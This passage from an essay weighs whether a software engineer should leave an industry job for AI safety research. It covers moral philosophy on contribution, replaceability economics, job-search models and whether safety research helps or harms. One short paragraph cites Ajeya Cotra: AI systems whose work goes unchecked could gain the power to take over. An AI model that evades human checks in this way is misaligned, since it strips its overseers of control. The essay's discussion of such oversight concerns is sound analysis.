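Dietz also thinks a person's well-being depends on the difference their actions make over a whole life, not on the difference each achievement makes separately. On this view, the donor makes the larger contribution if giving half the salary does more good than taking the job, and if earning and giving the money is difficult enough to count as an achievement. Wolf and Sen each offer more support than Dietz to an engineer who wants to do the research in person.

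AI could leave everybody, like Sisyphus, doing work that contributes nothing. Dietz cites a 2018 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Safety researchers may face this much sooner, since Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If AI systems could do all of the engineer's research equally well and at almost no cost, the engineer could still find it hard and absorbing but would no longer contribute by doing it. Before then, the engineer's contribution might shrink to the parts of the research that AI did badly.

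One response would be to keep the work for people. Sisyphus could ask Heracles to leave, and societies could ban machines that threaten people's jobs. Dietz thinks this is somewhat futile, even though Sisyphus would then be the only one able to move the boulder. Sisyphus gains nothing over his life as a whole, because the temple would have been built without him. If the goddess Athena sends Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake, Sisyphus does make a difference, but the world gains nothing, because all the characters together still produce one temple. Dietz therefore suggests measuring the value of contributions by what everyone's actions achieve together. He admits that the proposal is rough, but it fits career choice well. The engineer would add nothing to the world by talking an equally good applicant out of applying, or by refusing to use a tool that does the work faster.

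Success could also remove the opportunity to contribute. In another of Dietz's stories, Sisyphus becomes a gardener on an estate that has no weeds and no room for more flowers. AI safety researchers hope to end up in a similar position, where the danger is over and nobody needs their skills. An engineer who has built a life around the problem would then lose something, but could hardly want the danger to continue.

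The argument also affects the estimate of what is at stake. If future people will run out of ways to contribute, and a life adds value to the world only if it includes a significant contribution, then the distant future is worth much less than it would be if every happy life counted. Hazem estimates that about nine tenths of the people at stake are not yet born. Dietz concludes that reducing the risk of extinction might still be the best thing to do, but only if the chance of making a difference is somewhat higher. His conclusion depends on a strong premise, since most people would think that a happy life adds something to the world even if it makes nothing else better.

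### Helping without making the difference

Julia Nefsky argues that a person can be useful without making a difference. Her example, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), is that year's American presidential election. Many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton thought their vote would do something to get her elected. Nefsky doubts they thought a single ballot would decide the result, but she argues that they were right to think of themselves as helping.

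Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's conditions. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, both of these are true:

- the outcome might fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way;
- the outcome might occur, at least partly because enough people do.

The conditions rule out some work that looks useful. Passengers might bail out a sinking ship with buckets, not knowing that it has infallible pumps that will start just in time. If they bail fast enough, they will be part of the cause of the ship's survival, but no bucketful helps, because the ship was going to survive anyway. Heracles is like the pumps, so Sisyphus can take no comfort from Nefsky's account.

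The engineer is better off than Sisyphus. Nobody has guaranteed that AI will go well, and it might go badly partly because too few people work on safety. The engineer's research can therefore help by Nefsky's conditions, even if the nonprofit would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If the next applicant would certainly have written a particular safety test equally well, the engineer doesn't help bring about that test. But the engineer writes the test to help AI go well, and that outcome is still uncertain. The rejected applicant could have helped in the same way, so this is a better reason to value one's part in the work than to compete for the job.

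Dietz can accept most of this, since he says only that achievements that make a difference are especially important. Nefsky's account has met sharper criticism. She wants the reason to help to be strong enough to outweigh small pleasures and conveniences, but Asker argues that her account cannot ensure this across the cases it should cover. Fanciullo (2020), in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account has problematic results in some cases, that we may therefore have no reason to help in any case, and that any reason we do have is not the one Nefsky identifies. These objections matter less to the engineer than to a voter with no realistic chance of deciding an election, because a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to act if the estimates are anywhere near right. Nefsky's account is needed only to explain why the engineer's part is not pointless.

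Being part of a worthwhile group is not enough, however. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses a case in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand others are suffering from thirst in a desert. A cart will share out whatever water people give, so each pint provides one extra drop for each sufferer. Kutz's account of acting together implies that people have reason to give because they would be doing their part. Nefsky replies that giving a pint counts as doing one's part only if it helps. If doing one's part just means expressing solidarity, a person could keep the water and hold up a banner. Similarly, an engineer who mainly wants to belong to the AI safety community could go to its conferences and leave the research to somebody else.

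Nefsky also thinks that a duty to help in such cases is imperfect, meaning that people must do their part enough of the time, but not at every opportunity. Someone concerned about climate change has to avoid flying and driving often enough, but one Sunday drive is not wrong in itself. Donations and evening projects fit this pattern well, but a career is harder to fit because a single decision can commit most of a person's working time for years.

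### Extra weight for one's own projects

Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) argues that people need not always do what is best overall. They care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and he thinks that morality can take account of this. Scheffler therefore gives everyone a prerogative to count their own interests more heavily than other people's, up to a limit. In a simplified form, a person may stick to their own plan when

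*L* ≤ *M* × *C*.

*L* is what others lose because the person does not choose the best option, *C* is what the person would lose by choosing it, and *M* is the extra weight. If *M* is 1, the person must give their own loss the same weight as anyone else's, as consequentialism requires. Scheffler does not give *M* a value.

Suppose that the engineer loves the present job so much that leaving would be as bad as losing ten of the fifty years they have left, or a fifth of a life. The figure is invented and rather large. If a research career saves 30 lives, as on the sceptical version of Hazem's estimate, *M* must be at least 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 for the engineer to be free to stay. If it saves 1,650, *M* must be at least 8,250. The same weight applies to the engineer's other choices, and an *M* of 8,250 would let them leave a stranger to drown rather than lose a little over two days of their own life.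 Most people would find that monstrous, so anyone who believes the higher estimate will struggle to defend staying this way. The engineer can also lower *L* by donating, and would need no special permission to stay if the donations did as much good as the research career.

The two sides disagree about Unger's law professor, who could earn to give at a top firm. For Unger, *C* is small and *L* is so large that even a generous *M* could not excuse the professor for keeping the job. A defender of the professor can reply that giving up work one loves is a much greater loss than one would guess from a bank balance. How much Care demands depends on how badly institutions are failing, so a follower of Care could expect less of the engineer if governments had the danger under control.

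Another objection, from Shelly Kagan, is that the prerogative's formula doesn't distinguish between losses a person causes and losses they fail to prevent, so it would sometimes let people harm others for their own benefit. An engineer who enjoyed making AI models more powerful could use it to defend a job that endangered everyone. The prerogative therefore needs a separate rule against doing harm, and under that rule the objections to frontier companies apply again.

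### Marriages, careers and fair shares

Cholbi rejects the maximalist view because work, like marriage, shapes who a person becomes. He imagines Truman, who likes Stella, but not enough that marrying her would be good for him. Stella adores him, and her family and their friends hope for a wedding. Refusing would devastate far more people than accepting would, yet Truman has no duty to marry her. Cholbi thinks people should have similar freedom in choosing a career, and he quotes Care's remark that "one may be, in important part, one's career". But Care believed this and still put service first, so the link between work and identity does not settle whether people have that freedom.

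The comparison with marriage also supports the engineer less than it supports a musician considering retraining. Cholbi distinguishes careers from jobs. For example, Lionel Messi's career was football, and his job when Cholbi wrote was playing for Barcelona. The engineer would change jobs by moving to the nonprofit but stay in the same career, and Cholbi is stricter about jobs than about careers.

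Cholbi gives the example of Gina, a biochemist with two job offers. One is laboratory research, which she enjoys and which may eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant diseases. The other is lobbying for the approval of a drug that could help prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi would admire her for choosing the lobbying but denies that she is obliged to. If she were, she would also have to accept the next such job, and the one after that, and might never get back to the laboratory. Besides, several of her classmates could do the lobbying equally well.

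The point about the classmates is weaker than it looks, because a careful maximalist would agree with it. If someone else would lobby just as well, Gina adds little by taking the job, and the research may do more good. The point about endless demands is stronger, but it has less force for the engineer than for Gina. If AGI arrives around 2033 and the work is useful only until then, the demands on the engineer last about six years rather than a whole working life.

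Cholbi's own standard is that people should each do a fair share of improving the world through their jobs, meaning the share they would have if everyone else did theirs. Fair shares need not be equal, and people who have been fortunate or have more jobs to choose from probably owe more. Those who cannot find a suitable job can do their share through charity or volunteering.

Cholbi doubts that anyone can calculate a fair share precisely, but an invented example shows the rough scale. Suppose that AI safety needed 100,000 people for their whole careers and that ten million people could do the work. An equal share would be 1% of a working life, or about five months out of 40 years. The engineer already gives a tenth of the salary and could reasonably claim to have done enough. But no field can run on ten million people who each stay for five months. Some people have to do far more than their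 share of the research, and Cholbi's standard does not determine who. Under that standard, a person's share also does not grow when others do nothing. Cholbi considers this an advantage, since selfish people could otherwise add to everyone else's burden. But it also means that everyone except the selfish could meet their obligations while most of the work remained undone.

### When helping would also be better for the helper

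Scheffler's formula permits people not to help only if helping would make them worse off. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Theron Pummer considers cases where helping would make them better off. For example, someone could spend decades working in medicine or in music and would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much more, is better for them overall and would save many lives. *C* is then negative, so the formula does not allow them to choose music, but Pummer thinks they are still permitted to.

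To explain why, Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which help to make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which only help to make it permissible. A stranger's life is a requiring reason to save the stranger. If someone would lose both arms in the rescue, that loss is a permitting reason not to attempt it, and the rescue becomes optional. The musician must have a permitting reason that does not come from self-interest. Pummer doubts that this reason is the difficulty of a medical career, because a drug that made such work psychologically easy would not make it obligatory. The reason cannot be mere preference either, because a person who could save a stranger by pressing a button would have to press it even if they preferred not to.

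Pummer answers that people have a permitting reason to choose between options that differ in their valuable features, at least when no one else's rights stand in the way. The reason is stronger the more the options differ and the more the person favours what the chosen one offers. Music may give more room for artistic creativity than medicine, and someone may choose it partly for that. But if one career saved lives and another did not, and they otherwise differed only in whether one wore green or red glasses at work, nobody would be free to choose the one that did not save lives.

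By this test, the engineer's freedom to stay depends on how much the two jobs differ from day to day. Pummer sees little difference between a violinist's career and a violist's, and writing and testing code at the nonprofit might be just as similar to doing so at the technology company. If it is, the engineer has only a weak permission to stay, though the higher pay is also a valuable feature of the current job. A musician who could retrain as a safety researcher has a much stronger permission to refuse.

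Pummer thinks people have strong reasons to help even distant strangers at almost every moment of their lives. These reasons don't become constant obligations because sacrifices over a lifetime add up and strengthen the permission to decline the next one. The engineer's years of donating may count as such sacrifices. Helping might become obligatory if it would also make the person much happier and healthier and bring many deep friendships, but perhaps not for someone whose sole passion was music, if helping meant they could never return to it. Pummer does not say how many lives would be enough to override the permission, which is what an engineer who expects a catastrophe most needs to know.

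Pummer mainly defends a freedom to shape one's own life. In one of his cases, a driver is on the way to an interview for a career in music, which they mildly prefer to medicine. If they slow down, they can save a life by donating a dollar, but they will miss the interview. Pummer thinks they may drive on, though many people will find this hard to accept. He does not extend this permission to a bus driver who is taking a stranger to the same interview and has only a mild preference about the stranger's career. Choosing a charity is more like driving the bus, because the benefits go to other people. Pummer's view is compatible with the claim that it is often wrong to give to a charity when a more cost-effective one is available. The engineer might therefore be free to keep a job they love, but much less free to choose where the $30,000 goes.

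## Whether someone else would do the work anyway

If the engineer turns the nonprofit down, it will probably hire somebody else. The older chemist used this point to press George to take the weapons job, and on Dietz's account, being replaceable can make a job less valuable to the person who does it. Replaceability matters most to someone choosing by expected impact, who can count only what would not have happened without them. Anyone who weighs it needs to know how much of the work would get done anyway, and the usual way of estimating this is too simple.

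### Ten lives a week against nine

In MacAskill's simple version of the argument, Sophie might save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. But charity jobs are competitive, and if she declined, the charity would hire the next-best candidate, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. For one thing, the runner-up does not vanish. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The next-best candidate is then free to join a second charity, whose own next choice moves to a third. Sophie's case might continue in the same way, with invented numbers:

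- the first charity has Sophie, who saves ten lives a week, instead of the runner-up, who would have saved nine: a gain of one;
- the runner-up saves nine at a second charity, in place of someone who would have saved seven: a gain of two;
- that person saves seven at a third charity, in place of someone who would have saved four: a gain of three.

Sophie's decision now saves six lives a week instead of one. Six is the difference between the number she saves and the number that the person left without a charity job would have saved. If the third charity would otherwise have left its post empty, her decision saves the full ten. If the runner-up would have gone into banking, it again saves only one.

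Benjamin Todd analysed this chain in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He calls the comparison with a single replacement the Simple Analysis and the chain of further replacements the Iteration Effect. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the consequences at every step. He argues that these consequences typically settle which career is ethically preferable, even after allowing for moral limits on what people may do and for the example they set. If so, the choice usually depends on a sum nobody can work out in full, since the engineer may learn who came second for their job but will hardly ever learn who came second for the job that person took next.

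Small differences in skill can also have large effects. A slightly better fundraiser might raise $1 million where the runner-up would have raised $800,000, but might also persuade a donor who would otherwise have given nothing to give $1 million.

### How many jobs one more applicant creates

The simple argument also assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) asks how many extra jobs appear in an industry, on average, when one more person looks for work there. In the textbook model, the newcomer pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some workers respond by going elsewhere. If a small fall in pay leads employers to create *d* jobs and leads *s* people to leave, one more entrant adds

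*d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

jobs. The answer is a half when both sides respond equally. It is close to one when employers respond much more strongly than workers, and close to zero when they hardly respond at all.

An extra applicant usually doesn't change how many people employers hire, but occasionally leads an employer to create a post. The expected number of jobs an applicant adds is an average over all these cases. If 1,000 extra applicants would lead to 500 extra jobs, each adds half a job in expectation.

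Economists have few good estimates of these responses for particular industries, so 80,000 Hours offers only tentative ranges:

- close to 0 where a regulator or profession limits the number of places, as with British medical schools;
- less than 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because people can easily move to other well-paid work;
- perhaps 0.5 to 1 in charities, because many applicants strongly prefer that kind of work and will accept lower pay to stay in it;
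- close to 1 where an employer hires everyone who meets a high standard and cannot find enough of them, as GiveWell then seemed to do.

A reply under Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets and concludes that nobody should treat their direct contribution as negligible.

AI safety probably includes both extremes. Coefficient Giving's unfilled grantmaking posts resemble the last case, while a research programme with a set number of desks resembles the first. The engineer can combine the two ideas. Let *q* be the chance that the nonprofit creates an extra post for them, and *r* the share of their work that the next-best applicant would do. The engineer's real addition is then

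*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 70%, as in Hazem's estimate, and *q* is 50%, it comes to 65% of the engineer's work instead of 30%, which would more than double Hazem's result. But if the nonprofit would otherwise have spent the $200,000 that the extra post costs on something equally useful, the post adds little, so the larger figure applies only where the money would have gone unspent.

The reply under Kuhn's post calls a January 2013 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, "the best attempt I know" to model the problem. Christiano follows the chain of displaced workers out of the original field and into the rest of the economy, until nobody can trace the separate effects. He suggests that someone who picks a job for altruistic reasons slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to work for, whereas a donor slightly changes what people are willing to pay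 for. The choice between research and donating then depends on which change is worth more. He was unsure of the later steps and hoped that someone who knew more economics would correct them. He also says that the analysis fails if a person's values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the job. Perhaps nobody else would have considered much of the AI safety work available in 2013, but that is much less true now.

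### The retreat by 80,000 Hours

By 2015 Todd thought people were putting too much weight on replaceability. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he describes two common mistakes. Some people ignored the harm a job would do because they thought someone else would take the job if they didn't. Others dismissed jobs at excellent nonprofits for the same reason.

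The argument implies that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large benefit is still large. Todd gives reasons to expect that a substantial part of the impact remains. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and organisations often say that their top candidate is far better than the next. The runner-up could also do good elsewhere. His reply about harm does not depend on how large the impact is, because most moral theories that consider more than results forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

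Todd still thought replaceability was a reason to earn and give, since few people donate 30% or more of their income, but he now called it a relatively weak reason. He apologised for the oversimplified version of the argument, which he feared had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

He advised looking at more certain factors, such as the quality of the organisation and the candidate's fit for the post, or else asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire that candidate. Fit is a partial guide to replaceability, because someone who is exceptionally good at a job is unlikely to have an equal who could replace them. But an engineer who suits a post very well may still be one of twenty who do.

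### Alice's gamble

These arguments assume the person has a job offer. Most people considering a move into AI safety have to search for one and may not find one. MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, models this as a bet. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She plans to leave her job, spend up to six months applying for AI safety jobs, and return to her old work if she doesn't get one.

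The model uses four quantities:

- *c*, what the search costs her per year in lost pay and savings;
- *a*, the number of posts she can apply for per year;
- *g*, her yearly gain if she succeeds, counting her pay, donations and impact in the same dollars;
- *ρ*, the rate per year at which she discounts later benefits.

If each application has a chance *p* of success, she can expect *a* × *p* offers per year of searching. A gain of *g* every year, discounted at *ρ*, is worth *g* ÷ *ρ* today. Searching is therefore worthwhile while *a* × *p* × *g* ÷ *ρ* is greater than *c*, and the break-even chance per application is

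*p* = (*c* × *ρ*) ÷ (*a* × *g*).

The formula does not include the length of the search because a longer search increases the size of the expected gain or loss without changing whether the bet is a good one.

A failed six months would cost Alice $25,000, so *c* is $50,000 a year. With 24 applications a year and a discount rate of one third, which means looking about three years ahead, *c* × *ρ* ÷ *a* is about $690. Success would cost her $78,000 a year, $18,000 of it in donations she could no longer afford and the rest in lower pay. If she values the impact of the new job at $100,000 a year, her gain is $22,000 a year, and the break-even chance is 690 ÷ 22,000, or about 3% per application. At that rate, twelve applications would give her a 32% chance of an offer, so she can be right to try even though she will probably fail.

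The result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the new job's impact is worth $90,000 instead of $100,000, her gain falls to $12,000 and the break-even chance nearly doubles, to about 6%. If it is worth less than $78,000, no chance of success is high enough to break even. The applications are also less independent than the model assumes, because if one employer rejects Alice for lacking research experience, the next probably will too. In the extreme case, where every employer would make the same decision, twelve applications give her little more chance than one.

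MacKinlay suggests applying for a few posts before resigning. The engineer could do this in the evenings and give up almost nothing, so the break-even chance is close to zero. MacKinlay also mentions grants for people changing careers. A grant would help pay for the search, and being refused one would be a warning from someone who has seen many other candidates.

### A contest among applicants

Alice's calculation counts everything she would do in the new job as her contribution. MacKinlay corrects this by treating the job search as a contest in which a fixed number of posts go to the best applicants, and nobody knows beforehand how good each applicant is. How much a successful applicant adds then depends on how talent is distributed.

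As an invented example, suppose ten posts attract 100 applicants, and the average applicant would do $50,000 worth of good a year. If talent has a light tail, very good people are rare and exceptional ones are rarer still. With the exponential distribution, which MacKinlay uses for this case, the average person hired does $163,000 worth of good a year, but only $50,000 more than the person they displace. If 1,000 people apply, the average person hired does $278,000 worth of good a year, but the gap is still $50,000 because the person displaced is better too.

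In a light-tailed field, the successful applicant's real addition falls from 31% of their work with about ten applicants per post to 18% with a hundred. Hazem's guess of 30% is therefore about right for ten applicants but too high for a hundred. Alice would lose by moving in either case, because the $50,000 gap is less than the $78,000 that success would cost her.

In a heavy-tailed field, a few people are many times better than everyone else. If ability follows a heavy-tailed curve with the same average (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), the successful applicant really adds about half the value of their work, however many people apply. That is $78,000 with 100 applicants and about $247,000 with 1,000. Beating many applicants in such a field is evidence of being one of the exceptional people, whom nobody else could have replaced. A crowded field is still harder to enter, but if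 Alice succeeded, she would do far more good there than she gives up.

The field's interest differs from the applicant's. A failed six-month search by someone like Alice costs charities about $9,000 in donations, but another applicant may give the field a better hire. The table shows how much one more applicant adds to the field's work over three years, on average, when ten posts are open.

| Applicants | Value of one more, light tail | Value of one more, heavy tail |
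|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15,000 | $23,000 |
| 200 | $7,500 | $17,000 |
| 500 | $3,000 | $10,500 |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $7,400 |

Encouraging more people to apply becomes wasteful after about 170 applicants if talent has a light tail, but remains worthwhile up to about 680 if talent has a heavy tail. With 500 applicants, career advisers should discourage the next person in the first case and encourage them in the second. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI safety.

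A job search can be sensible for one applicant and still be a loss for the field. With 200 applicants and a light tail, an applicant who would take no pay cut has a 5% chance of a post in which the average person does $197,000 worth of good a year. Over three years, that chance is worth about $30,000 in expectation, more than the $25,000 the search costs. But the field gains only $7,500, which is less than the lost donations. The applicant has not necessarily miscalculated, since someone who mainly wants to do the work in person cares about holding the post and would not see the runner-up's equally good work as a substitute.

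MacKinlay thinks the waste could be enormous. In one heavy-tailed case, he estimates that the best number of applicants is about 11,600 but that about 178,000 would find it worth applying (revised from about 30,000 and over 400,000). He attributes the gap to each further application costing Alice only $690 while her search deprives charities of $18,000 a year, but this compares a single application with a whole year. A failed search costs her $25,000 and charities $9,000, so her own loss deters her more than theirs would. A more convincing explanation for waste is that some applicants credit themselves with the whole value of the job, and some advisers lose nothing when their advice fails.

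The contest also assumes that employers can tell exactly how good each applicant is. If they chose at random, a successful applicant would on average be no better than the person displaced, and so would add nothing by taking the job. MacKinlay asks employers to publish how many people reach each stage of their hiring rounds and to tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. Founding an organisation avoids much of the problem, because a founder creates posts instead of competing for one. Alice could also try to make her present employer take AI safety seriously, where she may have no competition.

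### What happens when people leave or arrive

The best evidence on replacement comes from outside AI safety. People usually leave jobs for reasons connected with the firm, such as falling sales, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of losing them. Unexpected deaths largely avoid this problem. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German administrative records to study 34,000 such deaths. The study compares small firms where a worker died in a given year with similar small firms where nobody did (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, 2017).

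After a worker died, the other workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. The death should have made no difference to their wages if the firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the going wage. The increases were mostly among people in the same occupation as the person who died, which suggests that firms depended on them to fill the gap. *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, an earlier version by Jäger and Heining, found that workers in other occupations lost pay when the person who died was highly skilled or specialised, presumably because their work had depended on that person's. Replacement was more costly where skills were specialised and where the local market for them was thin.

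AI safety research is specialised and its labour market is small, so the study is evidence against the assumption that a nonprofit can easily find somebody just as good. But the study is about losing experienced employees who know the firm, whereas the engineer would be new to the job. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when an established safety researcher resigns than of what happens when a newcomer never joins.

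The closest parallel for the effect of newcomers is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after its collapse, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012). Soviet mathematics had been strong in some areas and weaker in others, so some American mathematicians suddenly faced many new rivals and others faced few. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups' publications, citations and university posts.

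The Americans whose research overlapped most with the newcomers' became less productive. They were more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The several hundred gifted newcomers made up for the loss with their own work, but much of it took the place of other people's, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

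This is what the fixed-places model predicts, and it suggests that counting entrants can overstate a field's progress. Still, university mathematics had little new money in the 1990s, while AI safety funding is growing quickly. When funders struggle to spend what they have, a strong newcomer is less likely to displace someone else. Papers are also an imperfect measure, since the newcomers brought methods that Americans may have used for years afterwards.

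### What the training programmes can tell

Direct evidence from AI safety is mostly about how many people want to enter the field. According to Hazem, applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field is growing 1.25-fold.

At those rates, the number of applicants for each working researcher grows by 44% a year and triples in about three years. Hazem treats the gap as a reason to think that a new researcher is not fully replaceable. That may be right if few applicants can become good researchers, because those who can would be scarce. But the field may instead lack mentors and posts for many capable applicants, and then most of those who succeed could be replaced by someone else capable.

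Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a programme that takes 4% of applicants may be choosing among thousands of equally able people or picking out the few who meet its standard. To find out, someone would have to follow both people who narrowly won a place and people who narrowly missed one. If the two groups did equally good work five years later, the places would have made little difference to who contributed.

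Programmes seldom collect such data. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that organisers can easily count applications, completed fellowships and first jobs, but later careers are harder to track. Someone who looks like a success by the usual measures may still end up in an unsuitable job or burn out quickly. A high placement rate would show that employers wanted a programme's graduates, but not how much worse off those employers would have been with the next candidates on their lists.

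For the engineer, a rough answer from one employer is more useful than these averages. The nonprofit knows whether it left posts empty in its last few hiring rounds and how much better the people it hired were than the runners-up. If it has repeatedly failed to fill the post, the simple replaceability argument is wrong for that job, regardless of the acceptance rate at MATS.

### AI as the next-best applicant

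If some leading AI researchers are right, the engineer's most likely replacement in a few years may be an AI system rather than another person. They put the chance that AI systems would begin automating AI research during 2026 at 10%, rising to the 60% already mentioned by the end of 2028, according to *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*.

Safety research involves a lot of the same programming as other AI research, so a nonprofit that wants an engineer mainly to run experiments somebody else has designed could soon hand much of that work to AI agents. But finishing a project is harder than finishing single tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing any task that would take a person a few hours. It would finish a project that needed five such tasks in a row unaided about 3% of the time. A person who notices the failed step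 and repairs it is still doing something the agent cannot.

Safety research is especially hard to hand over to AI because the systems doing the work may be the ones whose safety is in doubt. Ajeya Cotra, who led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that checking everything the systems produce slows progress, but that people who stop checking give the systems the power to take over. So even an AI that writes a safety test as well as an engineer can't fully replace the engineer until someone has good reason to trust the test.

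Automation also changes how much a year of human work contributes. In Hazem's formula, a researcher's effect is proportional to their share of the field's total effort. If AI tools triple everyone's future output, the engineer's share stays roughly the same. If AI systems add ten times as much research as everyone in the field combined, and the engineer does only what the systems could do, that share shrinks to about an eleventh of what it was. It might not shrink if the engineer directs the systems or checks their work.

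Finally, work that will later be automated can still be worth doing now. Suppose that the engineer writes a safety test in 2027 that an AI system would have written in 2029. The engineer has made the test available two years earlier, which is worth a great deal if a company releases a dangerous model in 2028 and very little if nothing dangerous appears before 2030. So an engineer who expects rapid automation has a reason to start soon, and to ask the nonprofit which parts of the job it would still need a person to do in two years.

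## How far an uncertain estimate can guide the choice

Even if the engineer knew exactly how much of the nonprofit's work nobody else would do, they would still have to judge what that work is worth. Hazem's figure rests on guesses, and people may distrust such figures for different reasons. Safety work might do harm, one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe might be too small to justify devoting a career to it, or effects that last for centuries might be impossible to estimate. Each worry needs its own reply, because proving that the chance is not tiny, for example, would not settle whether the work helps.

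### Whether safety work helps or harms

Hazem assumes that research lowers the risk and estimates only by how much. Commenting on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, replied that all of the difficulty lies in making one's effect positive. He thinks it is very hard to have no effect, since even nonsense research does harm by taking up other people's attention, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, admired much of the estimate but thought its biggest omission was the possibility of harm. He believes that a lot of past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. He also suspects, less confidently, that work on today's models draws people away from more important long-term problems.

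The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends the work he did on it between 2017 and 2020. He is not persuaded by arguments that it did more harm than good, though he does not count every advance in the method as an advance in safety. A critic commenting on the essay attributes most of ChatGPT's success to the method, which the critic considers the only substantial difference from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. The critic adds that Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other company focused on capable models that had set up the method by then.

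If the critic is right, the research made a commercial boom happen sooner, which is an effect even if companies would eventually have found the method themselves. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefits, but the research's defenders can argue that the benefits were larger, because researchers need some way of training models to do what people want before they can study how it fails.

Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, makes a more general argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Company leaders and governments can easily understand some safety problems and are unlikely to release an AI system until those are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may release a system despite them. Solving an obvious problem may therefore only bring forward the release of a system that still has the obscure ones. This argument assumes that leaders would wait for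 the obvious problems to be solved. If competition would push a company to release a model that it knew had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, solving those problems would hardly change the release date and would make the model safer.

A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, the post with Jordan Taylor's 2022 table, listed other ways to do harm. Researchers may reassure governments too much because they want to speak well of their field and their employers. They may publish a dangerous idea to help their careers. Warnings about AI may also attract people who want to build it. Taylor revised the post to take such harms more seriously, but still thought they would have to be very bad to outweigh a real risk of extinction. This reply works for harms such as wasted money, but not for a higher risk of extinction, because the stakes then multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

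Hazem had not considered the problem and suggested a simple way to include it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling safety research cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%.

At even odds it is zero. More generally, if the work has a chance *p* of cutting the risk by *h* and otherwise raises it by *k*, it helps on balance only when

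*p* > *k* ÷ (*h* + *k*).

If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, the engineer has to be more than 75% confident that the work helps. The table uses Hazem's stated inputs and assumes that the possible benefit and harm are equal. Those inputs gave an estimate of 1,650 lives saved when a doubling was certain to cut the risk by 5%.

| Chance that the work helps | Expected cut in risk per doubling | Lives saved |
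|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1,650 |
| 90% | 4% | 1,320 |
| 70% | 2% | 660 |
| 60% | 1% | 330 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | −1% | −330 |

A modest chance that the work does harm affects the estimate less than the probability assigned to catastrophe, which can change it thirtyfold. But someone who thinks the work is about as likely to do harm as good has little reason to trust any positive estimate.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a model for comparing charitable causes that includes the possibility of harm. Users enter a range of values for each input, and the model calculates results for 150,000 random draws from those ranges. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the default settings for a small AI project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. These settings imply a 2.5% chance of success and a 1.1% chance of backfiring.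 If a backfire does as much harm as a success does good, the chance of harm cancels 43% of the expected benefit. Another reported setting seems to mean that a backfire is only 30% as large, which would lower that figure to 13%. The defaults are starting values for users to change, so they are not evidence of the real odds.

The model is more informative about how unstable such estimates are. When users allow for a long future, the average of 150,000 draws still swings between positive and negative, and it settles only after billions. This is because the project changes nothing in almost every draw, so a few draws with enormous future populations determine the average. The model also treats its inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. Rethink Priorities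 has no particular reason to think this correlation exists, but says the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the model's results.

Doubt about whether safety research helps is a reason for the engineer to be careful about which project to join. It doesn't favor staying in industry and donating to the same research, because the money would fund the same possible harm. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. He considers this more important than adjusting the inputs to a model. The engineer could ask the nonprofit who uses its results, and whether those results have ever delayed a release or only made a product more attractive.

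### Whether a tiny chance should decide a life

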